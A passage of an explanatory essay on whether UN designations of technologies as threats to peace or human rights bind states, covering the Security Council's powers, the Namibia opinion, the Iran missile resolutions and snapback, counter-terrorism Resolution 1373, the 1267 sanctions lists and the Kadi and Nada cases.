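# How UN bodies designate technologies as threats to peace and human rights, and whether the designations bind

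## UN bodies and the legal force of what they adopt

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 states. Its founding treaty, the United Nations Charter of 1945, commits it to keeping the peace and promoting respect for human rights. Several UN bodies pursue those aims partly by identifying dangers. They have described terrorism, epidemics, climate change and the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as threats to peace or human rights. In recent years they have turned to new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI).

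When a UN body calls a technology a threat, governments usually don't have to do anything about it. Such a statement, called a designation here, has no fixed legal effect. Its force depends on which body made it and whether that body had the power to give orders and used it. On questions of peace, only the Security Council can give orders to all UN members, and it often chooses to recommend instead.

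### The bodies and how they vote

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly created the Human Rights Council in 2006 and elects its 47 member states. The UN Charter does not mention the Human Rights Council. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff, and the International Court of Justice in The Hague is the UN's principal court.

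| Body | What it may adopt | Majority | Force for states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Resolutions, which may contain decisions, recommendations or both; presidential statements, which its president reads out | Resolutions: nine votes, with no permanent member against. Procedure: any nine votes. Presidential statements: agreement of all members | Decisions bind every UN member; recommendations do not |
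| General Assembly | Resolutions | Two-thirds of members present and voting on important questions, otherwise more than half | Recommendations, except on the UN's internal affairs |
| Human Rights Council | Resolutions, including ones that set up inquiries or appoint independent experts | More than half of members present and voting | Recommendations |
| Secretary-General | Reports and letters, including a referral to the Security Council under Article 99 | No vote | None |
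| International Court of Justice | Judgments between states; advisory opinions | More than half of the judges present | A judgment binds the parties to the case; an advisory opinion binds no state |

Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that, in the Secretary-General's opinion, may threaten international peace and security. The Council may then debate the matter, adopt a text or take no action.

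The Court cannot take up a question on its own initiative. The Assembly or the Security Council may ask it for an advisory opinion on any legal question, and under Article 96 the Assembly may authorise other UN organs and agencies to ask about legal questions within their work. A judgment in a dispute between states carries more force than an advisory opinion. Under Article 94 the parties must comply with the judgment, and if one does not, the other may turn to the Security Council, which can recommend or decide on measures to give effect to it.

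### From the finding of a threat to an order

The Security Council's power to bind states comes from Articles 24 and 25 of the UN Charter. Under Article 24, member states give the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. Because this obligation covers only decisions, lawyers spend much effort determining whether a given paragraph of a resolution is one.

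Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can decide a procedural matter with nine votes from any members. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto. In practice, the Council does not count a permanent member's abstention as a veto. In March 2026, Russia and China objected to a meeting on sanctions against Iran, but the vote was procedural and the meeting went ahead. Members had voted 11 to 2 to hold it, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, as the United Nations reported in *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. In September, the Council again split 11 to 2 with two abstentions, over a US draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring those sanctions. This time Russia and China could use their vetoes, and the draft failed, according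 to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026).

Article 39 opens Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on enforcement, and sets out two separate steps. The Council must first find that there is a "threat to the peace", a breach of it or an act of aggression, and can then recommend or order measures. The finding allows the Council to use its strongest Charter powers but does not require it to. Appeals judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) addressed this in 1995 in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with war crimes. They held that once the Council has found a threat, it can still proceed by recommendation, as if it had remained within Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes.

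A finding that something threatens peace does not by itself oblige states to do anything. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, lists an example from Resolution 2224 of June 2015, in which the Security Council determined that the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery remained a threat to international peace and security. That sentence contains no instruction for states to breach, so any duty has to come from another paragraph.

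The Security Council can also make weaker findings that resemble Article 39 determinations but are not made under that article. Under Article 34, in Chapter VI, the Council may investigate whether a dispute or situation is "likely to endanger" peace, and under Article 36 it may recommend procedures or methods of adjustment. A resolution can describe a danger in grave terms and still stay entirely within Chapter VI.

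The Council can order measures short of armed force under Article 41, such as cutting economic relations, transport links and communications, or breaking off diplomatic relations. If it considers that such measures would be inadequate or have proved so, it can take action by air, sea or land forces under Article 42. Article 48 allows it to require action from all members or only some of them. The Council can also aim a measure at a type of conduct rather than at one offending country, as it did for terrorism in Resolution 1373 (2001). In every case the duty falls on governments, and it affects companies and laboratories only through the laws and controls that their governments put in place.

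Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail if they conflict with its obligations under any other international agreement. If the Security Council adopted a decision banning the export of certain equipment, a government that had promised in a trade treaty to let that equipment through would still have to comply with the ban. A Council recommendation would not override the treaty promise, because a recommendation creates no Charter obligation.

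### How to tell a decision from a recommendation

Security Council resolutions do not mark each paragraph as binding or non-binding. The leading guidance is an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice (1971) on Namibia, then known as South West Africa. South Africa had governed the territory under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The General Assembly declared that the mandate had ended, but South Africa stayed. In Resolution 276 (1970), the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal, and in paragraph 5 it called upon all states to refrain from dealings with South Africa inconsistent with that declaration. The Court had to decide what this meant for other states.

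In paragraph 113 of the opinion, the Court rejected the objection that Article 25 applies only to enforcement measures under Chapter VII. It noted that Article 25 refers to "the decisions of the Security Council" without restriction, and that it sits directly after Article 24, among the provisions on the Council's functions and powers, not in Chapter VII. Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding, so Article 25 would be redundant if it covered only those decisions. The Council can therefore bind states without invoking Chapter VII.

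The other objection concerned language: the resolutions exhorted states and did not command them. In paragraph 114 the Court answered that one must analyse the language carefully before reaching any conclusion, and that the question has to be settled case by case. It gave four things to look at:

- the terms of the resolution;
- the discussions that led to it;
- the Charter provisions that the Council invoked;
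- any other circumstances that help to establish the legal consequences.

Applying this test, the Court noted that the preamble of an earlier resolution in the series, 269 (1969), had referred to members' obligations under Article 25. It read the resolutions together and held that both the declaration of illegality and the paragraph beginning "Calls upon", which can sound like a request, were binding decisions. They bound every UN member, including Council members that had voted against them and states with no seat on the Council.

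States therefore had to recognise that South Africa's presence was illegal. They could not make treaties in which South Africa acted on Namibia's behalf, send it diplomatic missions whose jurisdiction extended to Namibia, or enter into economic dealings that might entrench its authority there. The Court exempted acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, where non-recognition would only have harmed the inhabitants.

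Namibia is also the best evidence that some designations have legal consequences. The Court held that a binding determination that a situation is illegal "cannot remain without consequence". But finding a situation illegal is different from finding it a threat. Once the Council has declared a government's presence in a territory unlawful, it is fairly clear that other states must not help to maintain it. Calling a disease or a class of machines a threat to peace does not accuse anyone of breaking the law or establish what anyone should do next.

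The test has weaknesses. The Court did not rank the four considerations, so careful lawyers can weigh them differently, and its opinion is only advisory. States also mostly apply the test themselves, to texts in which they have a stake.

### Two texts on Iran's missiles

The Council has used both kinds of language about the same technology. It adopted Resolution 1929, its fourth round of sanctions on Iran, in June 2010 by 12 votes to 2, with Brazil and Turkey against and Lebanon abstaining, the United Nations reported. In one paragraph the Council "decides that Iran shall not" undertake any activity related to ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons. That paragraph is clearly binding, because it states a decision, "shall not" expresses an obligation, and the Council was acting under Article 41. Under the Namibia opinion, the resolution bound Brazil and Turkey as much as the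 states that voted for it.

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231* (2015), which provided for the end of the earlier sanctions resolutions once inspectors had confirmed that Iran had taken certain steps. Annex B of the resolution set out the restrictions that would replace them. Under paragraph 3 of that annex, Iran "is called upon not to" do any work on ballistic missiles "designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons", including test launches. This wording replaced a command with a call, and it covered only missiles designed to be capable of delivering nuclear weapons, where the earlier wording had covered any that could.

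One can reasonably argue that the call was binding anyway. The operative sentence, paragraph 7 of the resolution, begins with "Decides" and cites Article 41. The preamble also contains a reminder that Article 25 requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, and the same kind of reminder helped persuade the Court in the Namibia case.

The rest of the sentence tells against it, and I is hard to get around.

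Under paragraph 7(b), all states "shall comply" with most of Annex B and "are called upon to comply" with its paragraphs 3 and 7. The drafters presumably meant different things by the two phrases, since they put them side by side. A United Nations (2016) document on the changeover also distinguishes the two groups of provisions, using "requiring" for the first and "calling on" for the second. The Namibia resolutions had no such contrast within a single sentence. The history supports the same reading, since the Council already had a plain prohibition from 2010 and replaced it.

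After Iran tested missiles in March 2016, Council members had to take a position. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, argued that "a call is different from a ban", so a state that ignores a call has not violated it, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *US and Russia sharply divided over Iran missile tests*. Western governments read the paragraph as a ban, yet they spoke of a political obligation to comply. France called the launches a case of non-compliance, and the United States first called them a violation but later said only that they were "in defiance", according to the Lincoln Daily News' *Iran seen escaping U.N. sanctions over missiles due to ambiguous resolution*. These statements came after the vote, so they are weaker evidence than the discussions leading to it. Still, the American retreat suggests that Washington doubted a claim of breach would hold, since it had every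 reason to make one.

In his *Report of the Secretary-General on the Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231* (2016), the Secretary-General left it to the Council to interpret its own resolutions, but wrote that the launches were not consistent with the "constructive spirit" of the deal. The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, describes the missile wording as nonbinding and notes that the meaning of "designed to be" capable is also disputed. Under the Court's test, the nonbinding reading is the better one.

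The call on missiles was due to lapse in October 2023, but the older prohibition could return through a procedure known as snapback. Under paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231, a party to the deal could notify the Council of significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions. If it did not, the earlier resolutions, including 1929, would apply again as before. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution to continue the relief.

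Britain, France and Germany gave notice in August 2025. The Council did not extend the relief, and according to the United Nations, the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) lists penalties for developing ballistic missiles among the restored sanctions. Russia and China deny that the notice or the return of sanctions had legal effect. Russia argues that the three European states and the United States had lost the right to use the mechanism through their own breaches, including the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018. Both countries hold that the sanctions ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025.

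The European side has the stronger case on the text, since paragraph 11 sets no condition on the conduct of the state that gives notice. But paragraph 10 encourages the parties to use the deal's dispute procedures, and no court has ruled on the matter. The National reported in September 2026 that the committee meant to oversee the sanctions had no chair and could not work. Britain's ambassador said after the veto that the sanctions remained "binding on each and every UN member state". The veto did not affect their legal force, because it only blocked a new decision on monitoring, but it left the Council without its own experts to report on who was complying.

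### How far the Council can stretch "threat to the peace"

The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In the Tadić case, the defence argued that the Security Council had no power to create a criminal court, so the ICTY judges had to consider how much discretion Article 39 gives the Council. They called this discretion "very wide" and described a threat to the peace as a more political concept than an act of aggression. They held that civil wars qualify, even though the Charter refers to international peace, because the Council had treated internal conflicts in the Congo, Liberia and Somalia as threats and UN members had generally accepted the practice.

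The judges did say that the Council's power has limits, since a treaty created the Council and neither the text nor the spirit of the Charter places it above the law. They said that a finding of a threat must at least stay within the Purposes and Principles of the United Nations, set out in Articles 1 and 2 of the Charter. The International Court of Justice had quoted a similar view in 1971, from a statement the Secretary-General made to the Council in 1947.

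That limit is loose. The Purposes include preventing threats to the peace and solving international economic, social and humanitarian problems, so a sincere finding about almost any large cross-border danger would fit within them. The Tadić judges did not have to test the limit, because there had been fighting in the former Yugoslavia for years and the defence had by then stopped contesting that a threat existed. One of them, Judge Li, thought the court should not have examined the Council's resolution at all. In a separate opinion published by the ICTY, he called such questions political and said judges were "really ignorant" of them. His colleagues disagreed, though they accepted that the wider the Council's discretion, the less room a court has to review it.

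The judges were stricter about what the Council may do after a finding, and confined it to the measures in Articles 41 and 42. This limit is looser than it seems, because they also held that the list in Article 41 is only illustrative and that the one requirement is that a measure not involve the use of force. On that basis they upheld the tribunal, although a criminal court is very different from the listed examples, such as interrupting trade or telegraph links.

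The Charter is widely understood to be technology-neutral, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. The Charter's main rules on peace depend on effects rather than the means that produce them. Article 2(4), for example, prohibits the threat or use of force without naming any weapon, and the International Court of Justice observed in 1996 that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapons a state employs. Nothing in the wording of Article 39 would exclude a cyber operation or a piece of software, and the Council has already used the article for dangers that involve no armed attack.

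The study also finds some textual support for digital measures. Article 41 mentions interrupting "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", and some lawyers read the last phrase as covering computer networks. Article 42 is harder to adapt because it refers to air, sea and land forces. This textual support doesn't oblige the Council to act on a new technology, or ensure that its members would agree to. The study calls findings under Articles 34 and 39 fundamentally political.

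### The General Assembly and human rights

The General Assembly can discuss almost anything within the scope of the Charter, but on most subjects it can only recommend. Article 11 requires it to refer any question of peace and security on which "action is necessary" to the Security Council. Under Article 12, it may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Council is dealing with, unless the Council asks. A recommendation that treats a technology as a matter of international peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, while one that treats it as a matter of science or development normally needs only a simple majority.

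Assembly resolutions do bind on the UN's internal business. Article 17 has the Assembly approve the budget and divide the cost among the members, who must pay. A state whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. Article 22 allows the Assembly to create new bodies, so it could set up and fund a scientific panel on a dangerous technology. A government that had voted against the panel would still owe its share, but no government would have to follow the panel's advice.

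In the Namibia case, the International Court of Justice found that the General Assembly can do more than recommend. In specific cases within its competence, it may adopt resolutions that make determinations or "have operative design". The Assembly's resolution ending South Africa's mandate was one of these, because the UN had inherited the League's role as supervisor of the territory. But the Assembly had no means of making South Africa leave, so it turned to the Security Council. Outside such special roles, an Assembly declaration does not bind states by itself, though it may serve as evidence of customary international law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as legally required.

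The Charter has no equivalent of Article 39 for human rights, meaning that no article empowers a UN body to determine that something threatens human rights and then order states to respond. Article 55 requires the UN to promote respect for rights, and in Article 56 members pledge to act jointly and separately to that end. The Economic and Social Council, another principal UN organ, may make recommendations on the subject under Article 62. The Human Rights Council was created by the General Assembly and so cannot give states orders either. Article 2(7) also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

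Conduct that a human rights body warns about may already be unlawful. A human rights treaty binds the governments that have ratified it whether or not anyone at the UN has named a particular technology as a danger, and the warning may help to show what the treaty requires. The Security Council can also treat severe abuses as a threat to the peace and then order measures under Chapter VII. The duty to act then comes from the Council's decision, which is subject to all the rules on voting, vetoes and wording.

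## Terrorism: Resolution 1373 and the sanctions lists

The Security Council has gone further on terrorism than on most subjects in backing a general designation with orders. Before September 2001, it treated terrorism as a threat to peace mainly when a particular government or faction sponsored or sheltered terrorists. After the attacks on New York and Washington, it declared every act of international terrorism a threat and ordered all states to change their criminal law, but it did not define terrorism. The Council also separately sanctions people and groups that it lists by name, and European courts have found that some of the measures implementing those sanctions violated human rights.

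### From one government's conduct to a kind of conduct

In an early case, Britain, France and the United States blamed Libyan agents for the bombing of two airliners in 1988 and 1989, and made a series of requests to the Libyan government. In March 1992, *Security Council resolution 748 (1992)* determined that Libya's failure to respond fully to these requests, and to show by concrete actions that it had renounced terrorism, was a threat to international peace and security. It ordered all states to refuse flights to and from Libya, stop supplying it with arms and aircraft parts, and reduce the staff at Libyan embassies. Ten members voted in favour, and China and four others abstained. The measures were to last until the Council decided that Libya had complied.

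The Council used the same approach in October 1999 against the Taliban, the faction that controlled most of Afghanistan. The Taliban were sheltering Osama bin Laden, whom the United States had indicted for the 1998 bombings of its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. In Resolution 1267 the Council called the suppression of international terrorism essential to peace, but the threat it determined was the Taliban's failure to respond to its earlier demands. All states had to ground Taliban aircraft and freeze Taliban funds unless the Taliban handed over bin Laden within 30 days. The vote was unanimous, although Malaysia's ambassador supported the text "with a heavy heart" because of the likely effect on ordinary Afghans, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden* (1999).

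Both resolutions identified a party whose conduct was the threat and set out how that party could end the sanctions. The Council dropped this structure on 12 September 2001, when it condemned the previous day's attacks in *UN Resolution 1368 (2001)* and said it regarded them, "like any act of international terrorism", as a threat to international peace and security. The phrase covers future acts, including those by groups that do not yet exist. A threat defined this way has no natural end, because no government can end it by complying with a demand.

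That sentence did not require states to do anything. Two months later, ministers approved an even graver one in *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* (2001), which called such acts one of the most serious threats to peace in the twenty-first century, but it imposed no duties either. The duties came from a resolution that the Council adopted between the two.

### What states must do under Resolution 1373

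The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)* on 28 September 2001, and the UN's voting record shows all fifteen members in favour. The preamble repeats the wording of 12 September and states that the Council is acting under Chapter VII. The word "determining" does not appear, but the Council could hardly have meant that wording as anything other than an Article 39 determination.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 begin with "Decides that all States shall" and "Decides also that all States shall". Under them, every government must:

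- make it a crime to provide or collect funds for terrorist acts;
- freeze without delay the assets of people who commit, attempt or facilitate such acts;
- forbid anyone on its territory to make money or financial services available to them;
- deny safe haven to those who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts;
- bring those people to justice, with punishments that reflect the seriousness of the acts;
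- prevent terrorists from moving across borders, including through controls on identity papers.

These are ordinary law-making tasks, and the Council assigned them to every state with no end date. A lasting dispute arose over whether the Council may make general law in this way, chiefly in connection with Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction.

Paragraph 3 uses weaker language, in which the Council "calls upon" states to exchange information faster, cooperate in investigations, check that asylum seekers have not taken part in terrorism, and join the treaties on the subject. One of those treaties was a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, whose central offence closely resembles the one in paragraph 1. A government could therefore stay out of the convention but still had to enact much of its content.

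Under the Namibia test, "calls upon" can introduce a binding decision, but it probably does not in paragraph 3, because the drafters used "decides" and "shall" in the two paragraphs just before it. In January 2004, the Council referred in the preamble to *UN Resolution 1526 (2004)* to an obligation on all members to implement Resolution 1373 "in full". This confirms that the Council regarded the resolution as binding, but it is weak evidence that paragraph 3 is binding, because the reference is in a preamble and full implementation of a recommendation would mean only that a state had considered it.

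In paragraph 6 the Council created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, to monitor how states carry out the resolution. The Council called upon every state to report to the committee within 90 days and at intervals after that. Although the Council used "calls upon" even for reporting, every UN member had sent at least one report within about two years. The unanimous vote and the shock of the attacks probably influenced this more than the choice of verb.

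The committee cannot punish a government that does not comply with the resolution. It reviews reports, and a staff of experts, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, assesses countries and arranges technical help. In 2004 the Council told the committee to begin visiting states, but only with their consent. If a government refused to criminalise terrorist financing, it would be in breach of the Charter, but to act against it the Council would need a new decision, which any permanent member could veto.

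### A duty without a definition

Resolution 1373 refers throughout to "terrorist acts", but the Council never defined the phrase. Every government had to punish the financing of terrorism, but each could therefore largely decide what counted as terrorism. UN members had been trying for years to agree on a comprehensive treaty that would define it, but they disagreed about armed struggle against foreign occupation and the acts of state forces, among other things.

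Two other features of the text made the gap more dangerous for political opponents. It refers to human rights standards only in the clause on refugees, which is one of the calls in paragraph 3. In the next clause, the UN Security Council called on states not to refuse extradition because of claims of political motivation, though a dissident whose government has labelled him a terrorist may have such a claim.

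The Council partly repaired the omission three years later. According to the United Nations, members adopted Resolution 1566 unanimously on 8 October 2004 after intensive consultations. Paragraph 3 of *Resolution 1566 (2004)* describes acts that no political, religious or ethnic cause can justify. On the most natural reading, an act has to meet all of these conditions:

- the person intends to cause death or serious injury, or takes hostages;
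- the purpose is to spread terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation to do something or refrain from it;
- the act is already an offence under one of the international treaties on terrorism.

This fairly narrow description would exclude a strike, a critical newspaper article or membership of a banned party, even if a government disliked them. The Council also reminded states in the preamble that they "must ensure" their measures against terrorism comply with international law, including human rights law.

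But the description does not bind states as a definition. The paragraph opens with "Recalls" and then calls upon states to prevent and punish such acts. The Council did not decide that "terrorist acts" in Resolution 1373 has this meaning, or that states may not use a broader one. In paragraph 5 it called upon members to settle their remaining differences over the comprehensive treaty, which suggests it did not think it had settled the matter itself. A government with a broader definition can therefore say that it is carrying out the binding 2001 resolution and that the 2004 one is only guidance.

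Some governments have used broad terrorism laws against their critics. In 2012 an Ethiopian court sentenced the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison and the opposition politician Andualem Arage to life under a 2009 anti-terrorism law. Governments can also use financing laws against political movements. In April 2008 an Egyptian military court sentenced Youssef Nada, a businessman living abroad, to ten years for funding the Muslim Brotherhood, then Egypt's largest opposition movement. Nada said nobody had told him of the trial, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Nada v. Switzerland* (2012).

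It is harder to show that Resolution 1373 caused such prosecutions. Governments jailed opponents under security laws long before 2001, and neither example shows that a court would have acquitted anyone under a tighter UN text. The resolution legally required governments to pass laws against terrorism, but it gave no definition of terrorism by which to judge those laws.

### Sanctions against named people

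The sanctions that began with Resolution 1267 avoid the problem of defining terrorism, because a committee of the Council decides whom they cover. This committee, usually called the 1267 Committee or the Sanctions Committee, also consists of all Council members. At first it identified aircraft and funds belonging to the Taliban. In December 2000, in Resolution 1333, the Council extended the asset freeze to bin Laden and people associated with him, including members of al-Qaeda, and told the committee to keep a list of them. In January 2002, in Resolution 1390, the Council also barred them from entering or passing through any state's territory.

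A government has far less discretion under the sanctions lists than under Resolution 1373. Once the committee adds a name, every state must freeze that person's assets, whatever its own police or courts think of the evidence. In Resolution 1267 the Council also told states to apply the measures regardless of rights or obligations under any earlier treaty, contract or licence.

| | Resolution 1373 | Resolution 1267 and its successors |
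|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone involved in "terrorist acts" | People and groups on a UN list |
| Who decides | Each government, under its own law | A committee of Council members |
| Main duties | Criminalise, prosecute, freeze assets | Freeze assets, bar entry and transit |
| Main danger | Governments stretch the definition | The committee lists the wrong person |

For several years, a person on the UN list had nowhere to defend himself, though a person accused under national law usually can in a national court. The committee met in private, and governments said they could not overrule it.

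### Kadi: a European court annuls the freeze

On 17 October 2001 the Sanctions Committee published the name of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a resident of Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. Two days later the European Union added him to its own list, under a regulation that applied the UN sanctions in all its member states. This froze his funds there from 20 October. In November the committee listed the Al Barakaat International Foundation, based in a suburb of Stockholm. Neither Kadi nor the foundation received any evidence against them. A 2003 amendment to the regulation kept funds frozen but allowed national authorities to release money for basic expenses such as food, rent and medical treatment, unless the committee objected.

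Both sued in the EU's courts, and a lower court dismissed their cases in 2005. It reasoned that EU states had to obey the Security Council, so EU judges could review the regulation only against jus cogens, the small group of rules, such as the ban on torture, to which international law allows no exception. Britain, France and the Netherlands thought even this was too much review.

The European Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 3 September 2008. Its ruling, reproduced in NYU Law School's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008), distinguishes the UN resolution from the EU regulation that carried it out. The judges said they had no authority to review the resolution. They could review the regulation because it was an EU act, and every EU act must respect fundamental rights, which no international agreement could change. They also noted that the UN Charter lets states choose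 how to put Council decisions into effect in their own legal systems, so the Charter did not require the regulation to be immune from review.

The judges accepted that the EU could not warn people before freezing their money, because they would move it. But the EU had to give its reasons as soon as possible afterwards, and in almost seven years it had given none. The court found that the right to be heard and the right to judicial review "were patently not respected", and that the freeze was an unjustified restriction of Kadi's property rights.

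The court rejected the EU lawyers' argument that the UN's own procedure for removing names gave enough protection. According to NYU Law School's text of the judgment, the court reasoned that a listed person could request removal but could not take part in the committee's review or send a lawyer. The committee also decided by consensus, so any member could block a removal, and it did not have to disclose its evidence or explain a refusal.

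The judges annulled the regulation only as it applied to Kadi and Al Barakaat, and kept it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. They thought the freeze might still prove justified, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008).

The court also said that its ruling did not challenge the primacy of the Security Council's resolution in international law. This is correct, and EU governments still had to freeze Kadi's assets under Articles 25 and 103 of the Charter. But under EU law, they would soon be unable to use this regulation to do so. The Council's decision thus still bound states, but courts could strike down the domestic law needed to carry it out.

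### Nada: six years in an enclave

Youssef Nada, an Italian and Egyptian national born in 1931, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres inside Switzerland. He chaired a bank whose assets the United States blocked in November 2001, and the Sanctions Committee listed him two days later. Switzerland added him to its own sanctions list and, the following year, barred him from its territory. Because he could not leave Campione without crossing Swiss territory, he could not in practice reach the rest of Italy.

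For a while the local authorities let him cross the border anyway. UN monitors criticised this, and in October 2003 the canton of Ticino withdrew his permit. He had only one kidney and other health problems, but the Swiss authorities refused most of his requests to travel for treatment or to see his lawyers. They offered him two exemptions, one for a single day and one for two days, which he considered too short to be useful at his age.

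In May 2005 the Swiss federal prosecutor closed the criminal investigation against Nada because the accusations were unsubstantiated, but the government said it could not remove his name from the Swiss list while it was still on the UN list. The Swiss Federal Court agreed in 2007, though it acknowledged that his situation was practically house arrest and that he had no effective remedy. UN officials would not tell him which state had proposed his name or which one had opposed its removal. Italy asked the committee to delist him in July 2008, and the committee refused within ten days. It removed him in September 2009 after a request from the United States, which, according to the Swiss government, had originally proposed the listing.

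The European Court of Human Rights ruled in September 2012 that Switzerland had violated his rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy. It rejected his claim that he had been detained, because he could move freely within Campione and receive visitors.

In an earlier case the judges had presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it says so in clear and explicit language. That presumption did not help here, because the travel ban in Resolution 1390 was explicit. The judges held instead that Switzerland had some latitude, "admittedly limited but nevertheless real", in how it applied the ban, and had not used it. Switzerland could have looked harder for exemptions, encouraged Italy to act sooner, or told the committee promptly that its investigation had found nothing. Nada said it took more than four years to tell the committee, and the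 Swiss government did not deny this.

The argument that Switzerland had latitude in applying the sanctions is not very convincing. The judges relied partly on the words "where appropriate", which come from a paragraph urging states to enforce the sanctions more strictly. They also cited a motion in the Swiss parliament to apply the sanctions more selectively, but parliament passed it in 2010, after the committee had removed Nada's name, and a national parliament cannot loosen a Council decision. The exemption for travel "necessary for the fulfilment of a judicial process" is better support, but it would have covered only some of Nada's journeys. Three of the judges, Bratza, Nicolaou and Yudkivska (2012), in *Case of Nada v. Switzerland Joint Concurring Opinion*, agreed that Switzerland had violated his right to private life but had "considerable doubts" that it had enjoyed any real latitude.

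The court found that latitude and so avoided deciding whether a Council order prevails over the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 103 of the Charter suggests that it does. Under the judgment, governments cannot answer a human rights claim just by pointing to the Council's order. They must show that they tried to apply it in the least harmful way.

### The ombudsperson

The Council changed its delisting procedures in stages. Until 2006, a listed person needed the government of their country of citizenship or residence to request their removal. Resolution 1730, adopted that December, created a "focal point" that people could write to directly. The focal point did little more than forward requests, and it turned down Nada's first one.

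On 17 December 2009, fifteen months after the Kadi judgment, the Council adopted Resolution 1904, which created the office of an ombudsperson to receive complaints from people on the list. The judgment put pressure on the Council because successive lawsuits could have undone the sanctions in Europe. Pressure from states also contributed. Switzerland told the European Court of Human Rights that it had been pressing for fairer procedures with Germany and Sweden since 2005, and that a group of six states had proposed a panel of independent experts in 2008.

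In 2011, Resolution 1989 gave the ombudsperson's recommendations more weight. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions on that person end after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to keep them or a member refers the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after he applied to the ombudsperson. The ombudsperson still lacks a court's power to decide cases, because the Council can make the final decision and a permanent member can use its veto there. The office also does not help people whose assets a government has frozen on its own initiative under Resolution 1373, since their names are not on this UN list.

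### The internet, drones and AI

The Council has dealt with technology more consistently in its counter-terrorism work than on any other subject, according to Security Council Report. Most of what this work has produced on technology is recommendations or expressions of concern.

| Text | Technology | What the Council or its committee did | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373 (2001), paragraph 3 | Communications technology | Called for faster exchange of information on terrorists' use of it | No |
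| Resolution 2178 (2014) | Internet and other communications | Urged states to cooperate in stopping terrorists from using it for incitement | No |
| Resolution 2341 (2017) | Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Called on states to reduce risks and prepare responses | No |
| Resolution 2396 (2017), paragraph 15 | Biometric data | Decided that states shall develop systems to collect it | Yes |
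| Resolution 2617 (2021) | Drones | Noted with concern their growing use in terrorist attacks | No |
| Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles (2023) | Drones | Committee advice on laws, detection and response | No |
| Algeria Guiding Principles (2025) | Virtual assets and online payments | Committee advice on preventing terrorist financing | No |

The binding clause in Resolution 2396 covers technologies that governments use against terrorists, such as fingerprint databases and facial recognition. The Council required states to collect the data in line with human rights law, but let them decide on the safeguards. Because states still have not agreed on a definition of terrorism, a government that counts its critics as terrorists can claim that a database of their faces complies with the resolution.

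The two sets of guiding principles came from the Counter-Terrorism Committee, which had promised them in its Delhi Declaration of October 2022. It also planned a set on the internet and other communications technology, but had not adopted one by March 2026. Security Council Report suggests that the subject is more politically sensitive, and that drones and digital finance already had international technical standards the committee could build on.

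So far, the committee's expert staff have done most of the Council's work on AI and terrorism. They track terrorists' possible use of generative AI, deepfakes and self-driving cars. In a November 2025 report with the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, they noted that AI could help both protect and attack critical infrastructure. This monitoring places no duty on states.

The general orders in Resolution 1373 (2001) may matter more for new technologies than the texts that name those technologies. Paragraph 1 requires states to criminalise the collection of funds for terrorist acts "by any means", which covers cryptocurrency as well as cash. Paragraph 2 requires them to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists, including armed drones. They must also refrain from "any form of support, active or passive" to people involved in terrorist acts, so a government that knowingly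 gave such people an AI system to plan an attack would breach the resolution. It would be much harder to argue that a government must stop a company from publishing a general-purpose AI model that terrorists might misuse. Paragraph 2 does require "the necessary steps" to prevent terrorist acts, but the Council has never said that those steps include controls on such software.

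## Weapons of mass destruction: Resolution 1540

The closest precedent for a binding worldwide rule about a class of technology is *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which the UN Security Council adopted on 28 April 2004. It ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for making them, from anyone acting without a government's authority. In 1992 the Council had called the spread of these weapons a threat to peace without ordering states to do anything about it. All fifteen members voted for the resolution, although Algeria and Pakistan said that the Council had no general power to make law.

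### The statement of January 1992

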